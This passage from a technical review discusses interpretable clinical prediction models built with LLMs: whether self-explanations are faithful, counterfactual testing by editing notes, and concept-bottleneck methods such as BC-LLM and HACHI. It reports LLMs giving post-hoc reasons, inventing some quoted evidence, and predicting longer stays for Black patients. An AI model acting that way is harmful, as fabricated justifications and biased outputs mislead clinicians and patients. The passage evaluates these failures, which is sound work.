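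The problem is easier to see when an LLM explains a different model's predictions. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), an LLM explained predictions that boosted trees had made from structured data. Dividing the work into steps made the explanations more readable, but they did not reliably mention the features that had driven the predictions. The comparison used only 14 cases.

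Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether LLMs' answers depend on the reasons they give. They asked six LLMs 150 medical exam questions and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. The share was lower when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the LLMs use shortcuts and justify their answers afterwards.

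A more innocent explanation is that several findings often support a correct diagnosis, and a good doctor would not abandon it because one was missing. Wrong answers may also change more easily whatever is removed. The test did not include random deletions, so it cannot separate these possibilities.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) tested whether the passages an LLM cites as evidence affect its prediction. Two LLMs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted from a clinical trial's protocol whether the trial would be completed, and each cited up to five passages. Deleting the cited passages changed the predicted probability more than deleting random passages of the same length, by a ratio of 1.4 for DeepSeek and 1.2 for GPT. For 37% of the protocols, deleting the cited passages did not change DeepSeek's probability at all. The ratio was 2.6 for a linear model that adds up named concepts. When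 the task was to estimate how many participants a trial would have, all three models had ratios between 1.8 and 1.9, so the LLMs' reasons were not always less faithful than the linear model's.

Shen also searched the protocols for the LLMs' quotations and could not find between 16% and 19% of them. A hospital could easily automate this check by searching clinical notes for the quoted phrases. It would catch invented evidence, but not real evidence that the model had ignored.

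Some results are more favourable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked LLMs to edit a text so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. Some prompts made the edits look more like human reasoning but less faithful, so a convincing explanation may reflect the prompt more than the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that LLMs' explanations do help an observer predict their behaviour. One of its tests shows the observer an LLM's assessment of one patient's diabetes, with its reasons, and asks the observer to predict its assessment of a slightly different patient. This standard also suits nurses, who need to know how the score would change if the facts were different.

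An LLM may still misjudge how large a change is necessary. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), LLMs proposed changes to tabular data that were meant to alter their predictions. The leading models' changes nearly always worked but were far larger than necessary. A patient might hear that her blood pressure would have to fall to 110 for a low-risk prediction when 125 would have been enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that the ability to name a change that would alter an answer is different from the ability to identify the facts that support the current answer.

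### Changing one fact at a time

A hospital can test what would change a model's prediction by editing the note and running the model again, instead of relying on the model's own account. Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeVisE* with 1,001 notes on intensive care patients, which they cut down to what staff knew at admission. They changed one of six vital signs or the patient's age, gender or ethnicity, such as raising the heart rate from 89 to 120, and left the rest of the note unchanged. Eight LLMs then predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care.

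The predicted risk of death should rise when a vital sign worsens and fall when it improves. The table shows the averages for the eight LLMs, with full notes and with a short template containing only the facts being tested.

| | Full notes | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death moved in the expected direction | 67.1% | 87.9% |
| Prediction switched between death and survival | 4.4% | 21.9% |

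The LLMs responded to vital signs much more consistently when the input contained nothing else. The response can reasonably be somewhat weaker in a full note, because one measurement should matter less when the model also has the patient's history. But a third of the changes to vital signs in full notes moved the predicted risk the wrong way or not at all. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model specialised in medicine, moved it the right way only 54.8% of the time.

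A model whose predictions move in the expected direction can still be inaccurate. Phi4-14B had the best directional result on full notes, at 73.1%, but classified only 28% of the patients correctly. The expected directions are also debatable. The scale rates a systolic blood pressure of 125 as worse than one of 95, although low pressure is often the greater worry in intensive care. Some of the edited values, such as a heart rate below 10, would rarely appear in a real admission note.

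The test also revealed differences that cannot be justified in that way. Changing only the patient's gender or ethnicity altered the predicted length-of-stay category in up to 23% of cases. Where the differences were significant, most of the LLMs predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter stays for White patients, Asian and Pacific patients, and women.

Staff could run similar tests on a readmission model by replacing "lives alone" with "lives with her husband", or "denies chest pain" with "reports chest pain". This works for any model, including one that a hospital can use only through a company's service, and it shows how the model behaves without requiring anyone to interpret its internal numbers. But the edited note may contradict itself, for example if it still mentions a daughter who worries about her mother being on her own. Staff also have to think of the fact to change,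 and they would not test the effect of a priest's visit unless they already suspected it mattered. A hospital would therefore still need a method such as SHAP or CAST to suggest what to test.

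## Can language models supply features for an interpretable model?

An LLM can read each clinical note and answer questions about it, such as "Does the patient live alone?", and a logistic regression can then predict the outcome from the answers. In three studies, models that used the best version of such features to predict death, readmission or transplant decisions had AUROCs 0.01 to 0.07 lower than models that used the full text of the notes. In one of these studies, the gap for predicting death grew to 0.15 when answers were limited to yes or no. If the list of questions is short, a person can follow how the answers lead to the predicted risk, but not how the LLM arrived at each answer. The method is therefore interpretable only if staff can check the answers against the patient's chart.

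### From questions to a risk score

Researchers call this kind of model a concept bottleneck model, because everything it uses about a patient has to pass through a limited set of readable concepts. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* describes an early example that first scored features of an X-ray, such as a narrowed joint space, and then identified arthritis from those scores.

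Suppose a hospital asks an LLM four questions about the woman who lives alone. A nurse has added to the woman's note that her daughter doubts she will cope at home. All four weights below are invented, and the first three come from the earlier example.

| Question | Answer | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Has the patient fallen in the past month? | Yes | +0.9 | +0.9 |
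| Does the patient live alone? | Yes | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Does the patient have chest pain? | No | +0.8 | 0 |
| Does anyone doubt that the patient will cope at home? | Yes | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Sum (z) | | | −0.8 |
| Risk (p) | | | 31% |

The last question would be hard to answer with the keyword rules and medical dictionaries described earlier, because staff can express that doubt in many ways. A nurse who finds that the daughter's remark dates from a previous stay can change the answer to "no", which lowers the predicted risk to 18%.

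In *CHiLL* (2023), McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues tested an early version on intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They used Flan-T5, an LLM small enough to run on a single graphics card, so no notes had to leave the hospital. They asked it whether each patient had any of the ten most common diagnoses, whether the patient had a chronic illness, and whether the condition was life-threatening. A logistic regression then used the answers to predict either readmission within 30 days or, from the first 48 hours of notes, death in hospital.

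| Input to the prediction | Readmission, AUROC | Death, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, 30,000 words | 0.694 | 0.872 |
| Word counts, 100 words | 0.613 | 0.787 |
| 12 questions, answered with a probability | 0.626 | 0.806 |
| 12 questions, answered yes or no | 0.603 | 0.719 |
| Flan-T5 asked for the outcome directly | 0.579 | 0.816 |

When Flan-T5 answered with a probability, the 12 questions scored slightly higher than 100 words but about 0.07 lower than the full vocabulary. On another task, identifying which conditions patients had, the gap to the full vocabulary was 0.11. Yes-or-no answers are easier to interpret but did worse, especially for deaths. These gaps are weak evidence of what well-chosen questions could achieve, because McInerney and colleagues chose most of theirs because they were common diagnoses, and Flan-T5 is far weaker than current LLMs.

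### Searching for better questions

Clinicians could write the questions themselves, but there is no limit to the facts they could ask about. Even for smoking, they could ask whether a patient smokes now, used to smoke or is trying to quit. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduced BC-LLM, a method that has an LLM propose questions and uses patients' outcomes to select which ones to keep.

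1. The LLM lists key phrases from each training note, such as "acute kidney injury". A regression finds the phrases that best predict the outcome, and the LLM uses them to write a first set of questions.
2. The program drops one question and randomly selects some of the patients, for example half. A regression on this group finds the phrases that add most to the remaining questions.
3. The LLM sees those phrases and proposes several replacements, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
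4. The LLM answers the proposed questions for every patient.
5. The program compares the old and new sets of questions on the patients it did not select in step 2, and decides whether to make the replacement.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 for each question in turn and goes through the whole set several times. In the simplest version, with one proposed replacement, the probability of accepting it is

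α = min{1, p(y_B | y_A, new set) / p(y_B | y_A, old set)}

Group A contains the patients used to generate the proposal, and group B contains the rest. Each p is the probability that a model assigns to group B's actual outcomes after learning from group A with that set of questions. The program always accepts a new set that makes those outcomes twice as probable, and half the time it accepts one that makes them half as probable. Sometimes accepting a worse set keeps the search from settling too early on the first reasonable one.

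BC-LLM keeps a collection of the question sets it visits and averages their predictions. A question that appears in most of them has stronger support from the data than one that appears in a few. Feng and colleagues tested the search on real notes with simulated outcomes that depended on five known facts, including smoking and unemployment. They did not tell the LLM what it was predicting. With 400 notes, the method predicted as well as a model that had the correct questions from the start. It could not narrow the smoking question to one wording because several versions received nearly the same answers.

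Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM on real outcomes by predicting readmission among patients with heart failure. The hospital already had a model based on laboratory results and routine measurements, with an AUROC of 0.60. BC-LLM learned four questions about the notes from 1,000 patients, combined them with the existing model's risk score, and reached an AUROC of 0.64 on another 500 patients. Feng and colleagues call this substantially better, but the interval around 0.64 runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain could be due to chance.

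A bag-of-words model reached only 0.52 in the same test, perhaps because 1,000 patients were too few for it to learn so many weights. Asking questions may therefore not reduce accuracy, and may even improve it, when a hospital has few patients to learn from.

Four clinicians rated the relevance of each concept from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and those of the other methods averaged at most 2.1. The clinicians liked that some concepts suggested actions the hospital could take, such as making sure patients had follow-up appointments. These ratings measure how sensible the questions look, and a sensible question can still predict poorly. The final model is also less simple than a set of four questions, because it averages several such sets. Ten different concepts appear in the published results, including drug use, uncontrolled diabetes and a "complex medical history".

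### Adding clinicians to the search

HACHI, the system in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), keeps the best-performing question at each step of its search instead of averaging many sets of questions. After each round of the search, clinicians and data scientists spend an hour or two reviewing the questions, the weights and the patients the model got wrong, and then revise the LLM's instructions.

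One team used anaesthetists' preoperative notes to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury within seven days of surgery. The first ten questions gave an AUROC of 0.60. The team noticed that these questions covered only the patient's health, because the instructions had not mentioned the operation. Adding surgical risks raised the AUROC to 0.70, and adding more precise definitions and a prompt to consider medications raised it to 0.73. On patients from a later period, the three versions had AUROCs of 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, compared with about 0.67 for an established risk score.

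The final model is short enough to turn into a points score. The last column below shows the points, rounded as described earlier, with 0.25 as one point.

| Does the note mention... | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | +1.05 | 4 |
| Major or high-risk surgery | +0.91 | 4 |
| Fast heart rate or palpitations | +0.88 | 4 |
| Active infection throughout the body | +0.72 | 3 |
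| Heart failure | +0.64 | 3 |
| Sleep apnoea | +0.51 | 2 |
| Urgent or emergency surgery | +0.50 | 2 |
| Obesity | +0.39 | 2 |
| High blood pressure | +0.31 | 1 |
| Minimally invasive surgery | −0.74 | −3 |

A hospital would need to recalibrate the model before using its probabilities. Half of the patients in the study had kidney injury by design, but the complication follows only 2% to 25% of operations, so the model would otherwise greatly overestimate most patients' risk. Feng and colleagues also did not report how word counts or a neural network performed on the same notes, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by using these ten questions instead.

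*Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, using an LLM to develop clinical decision rules that people can audit.

### What readable features cost in accuracy

*ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) measured the loss of accuracy by comparing language models trained on full notes with the same models trained on answers to questions about those notes. The task was to predict death in intensive care from admission notes, which the researchers reconstructed from discharge summaries by keeping only what staff would have known at admission. An LLM read 1,000 of these notes and suggested 20 questions for each. The researchers merged the duplicates, kept the 50 questions with the highest total importance, and had the LLM answer them for every patient.

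The table gives the best AUROC for each of the two LLMs that wrote and answered the questions, on 2,050 test patients, half of whom had died.

| LLM that wrote and answered the questions | 50 questions and answers | Full notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.860 | 0.889 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.869 | 0.882 |

The loss is small, but a fine-tuned language model still turns the answers into a prediction. As K and colleagues acknowledge, a reader can see what information the model received but not how each answer affected the predicted risk. The answers are also free text, so 50 of them can carry much more information than 50 yes-or-no answers. For example, the reply to "what is the patient's physical exam status?" could contain a paragraph of findings. A logistic regression on yes-or-no answers would probably lose more accuracy.

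Many of the questions added little. The LLMs answered "N/A" to 40–50% of them because the note lacked the information or the question did not apply. With Llama, the ten highest-ranked questions gave an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.854 for all 50 in the same model. With Qwen, the top ten gave only 0.741, and it took 20 to reach 0.849.

In *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants*, Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared features extracted by an LLM with word counts. They studied 3,704 people whom a San Francisco hospital had assessed for a liver transplant. GPT-4 Turbo extracted 23 social and psychological factors from the assessment notes, such as housing, alcohol use and whether the patient had a caregiver. Boosted trees then predicted two staff decisions: whether the assessment recommended a transplant and whether the hospital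 put the patient on the waiting list.

| Features from the notes | Recommendation, AUROC | Waiting list, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| LLM's answers | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Medical concepts from cTAKES | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The gaps of 0.04 and 0.05 between the first two are as large as the biggest gap between word counts and LLMs in the cancer study described earlier, though Robitschek and colleagues describe their predictive power as similar. Some of the word counts' lead may come from words in the notes, such as "recommendation", that can give away the decision. The LLM's answers are much easier to interpret, because a question such as "Has the patient used alcohol in the past 6 months?" has a definite meaning, while the word-count model relied on terms such as "poor", "lack" and "intact".

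In the study of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung condition, using readable features does not seem to have reduced accuracy. The task was diagnosis, in 1,953 intensive care patients. An LLM extracted eight yes-or-no concepts from the notes, and adding them to structured data raised a concept bottleneck model's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.78. The model was right for 79% of patients, compared with 78% for a neural network that combined the structured data with ClinicalBERT's embeddings of the notes. A logistic regression with the eight concepts also had an AUROC of 0.78, so a simple model could combine the extracted concepts as well as a more complex one.

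These results probably overstate how well the method would work on new patients. The LLM processed discharge summaries, which doctors write after the stay, and the clinician who assigned the diagnoses had also read the patients' notes. One of the eight concepts was the LLM's overall assessment of whether the patient had ARDS, but that concept does not explain most of the gain. Adding it alone raised the AUROC to 0.72, while adding only pneumonia raised it to 0.76.

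### Checking the answers against the chart

How often an LLM answers incorrectly depends heavily on the question. In the liver study, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with experts on 86% of answers across 101 notes, but agreement ranged from 98% for unstable housing to 70% for whether patients understood their illness. In the ARDS study, the LLM found 96% of the patients with pancreatitis, but only 24% of its "yes" answers were correct. At the study's rate of 2.7%, about 27 of every 1,000 patients have pancreatitis. The LLM would report it in about 108 of the 1,000, of whom 26 have it and 82 do not. One likely reason for the false positives is that the program split long notes into pieces and recorded a "yes" if the LLM answered yes for any piece.

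A weight on "pancreatitis" in such a model would mostly describe patients without the disease, because it applies to the LLM's answer and not to the condition. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians could answer HACHI's questions themselves during a consultation. If the LLM said "yes" too readily in training, a clinician's "yes" would be stronger evidence than the weight reflects. Before relying on such a score, a hospital should have staff answer each question for a random sample of charts, count the LLM's errors on each question, and test the score using the staff's answers.

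Software can catch only the most obvious errors. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) uses an LLM to extract values from which boosted trees estimate the risk of appendicitis in children. Before the trees run, a program deletes implausible values. This would catch an impossible temperature but not a fall that never happened. A person who spots such an error can correct it. In one ARDS case, the model missed the diagnosis because the LLM wrongly reported a cardiac arrest, and correcting that one answer produced the right result.

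Staff can check an answer without knowing how the LLM reached it if the question is about something in the chart. McInerney and colleagues recommend questions such as whether the patient has an enlarged heart. The answer to "Is the patient at risk of death?" would predict death well, but it is itself a prediction, so the LLM would become the black box. Their own question about life-threatening conditions comes close to asking for such a prediction. Adding it and the question about chronic illness raised the AUROC for death from 0.752 to 0.806. A hospital could also require the LLM to quote the sentence that supports each answer, so that a nurse can find it quickly.

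An answer can match the patient's chart and still be unfair to the patient. One of the liver study's questions was whether the patient had been dishonest or misleading during the assessment. A "yes" may accurately report what a social worker wrote, but the social worker may have been wrong. Checking the answer against the note would not reveal such an error, although a patient who saw the question could dispute the answer.

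Probabilities cause a less visible problem, because a patient's likely outcome can influence them. For example, if neither of two notes mentions living arrangements, the LLM might estimate a 60% chance that a frail patient lives alone and a 20% chance that a fit one does. The "lives alone" feature then partly measures frailty. Feng and colleagues warn that such "soft" concepts can leak information about the outcome, and that the risk is greatest when developers jointly train the part that scores the concepts and the part that predicts the outcome.

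In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned coded health records into text and had an LLM either summarise each patient's risks or fill in a standard form. With ten training patients for each outcome, the average AUROC over 15 tasks was 0.701 with the summaries and 0.649 with the forms. With all the training patients, the figures were 0.772 and 0.763. Removing the interpretive language from the summaries reduced accuracy noticeably when there were few training patients, but hardly at all when there were many. A hospital with little data therefore has the most to gain from features that include the LLM's judgement, but those features are harder to check.

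A hospital could check for this influence by taking patients whose charts show that they live with someone and comparing the LLM's probabilities of "living alone" between those who were readmitted and those who were not. If the probabilities are higher for the readmitted patients, the answers reflect more than whether a patient lives alone. Offering "not stated" as an answer and accepting only firm answers would reduce the problem. In *CHiLL*, using firm answers lowered AUROC by 0.023 for readmission and 0.087 for death, but some of that loss may come from discarding genuine uncertainty about the facts.

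A question can also leak the outcome even when its answer is correct. HACHI's other project was to diagnose brain injuries in children who had hit their heads. The first round had an AUROC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One question was about a "brain bleed", which doctors usually discover from a scan, and the team found that many children had arrived from other hospitals already diagnosed. Another was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, so its answer depended on what staff had chosen to record. The AUROC fell to 0.90 after the team removed the children who already had a diagnosis or scan results and required every question to be about the patient. Staff can check for such leaks by finding the sentence behind each answer and confirming that it was written before the time of the prediction.

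The next version gave a higher risk to children with a normal level of consciousness, so the team accepted only questions whose weights had the direction the LLM expected. A rule like this would have rejected the pattern in which asthma seemed to protect people with pneumonia. But because the rule guarantees that the weights look sensible, a clinician can no longer treat them as evidence that the model has learned the right thing.

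Missing questions are the hardest errors to notice, because every answer can match the chart even when nobody asked about an important fact in it. All ten answers in the first kidney injury model could have been correct, but none of its questions covered the operation. Staff can look for such gaps by reading the notes of patients who had the outcome despite a low score. They can also train a word-count regression on the same notes. If it predicts much better than the question-based model, the words with the largest weights may show staff which question is missing, or they may be leaks that give away the outcome and were rightly left out of the questions.
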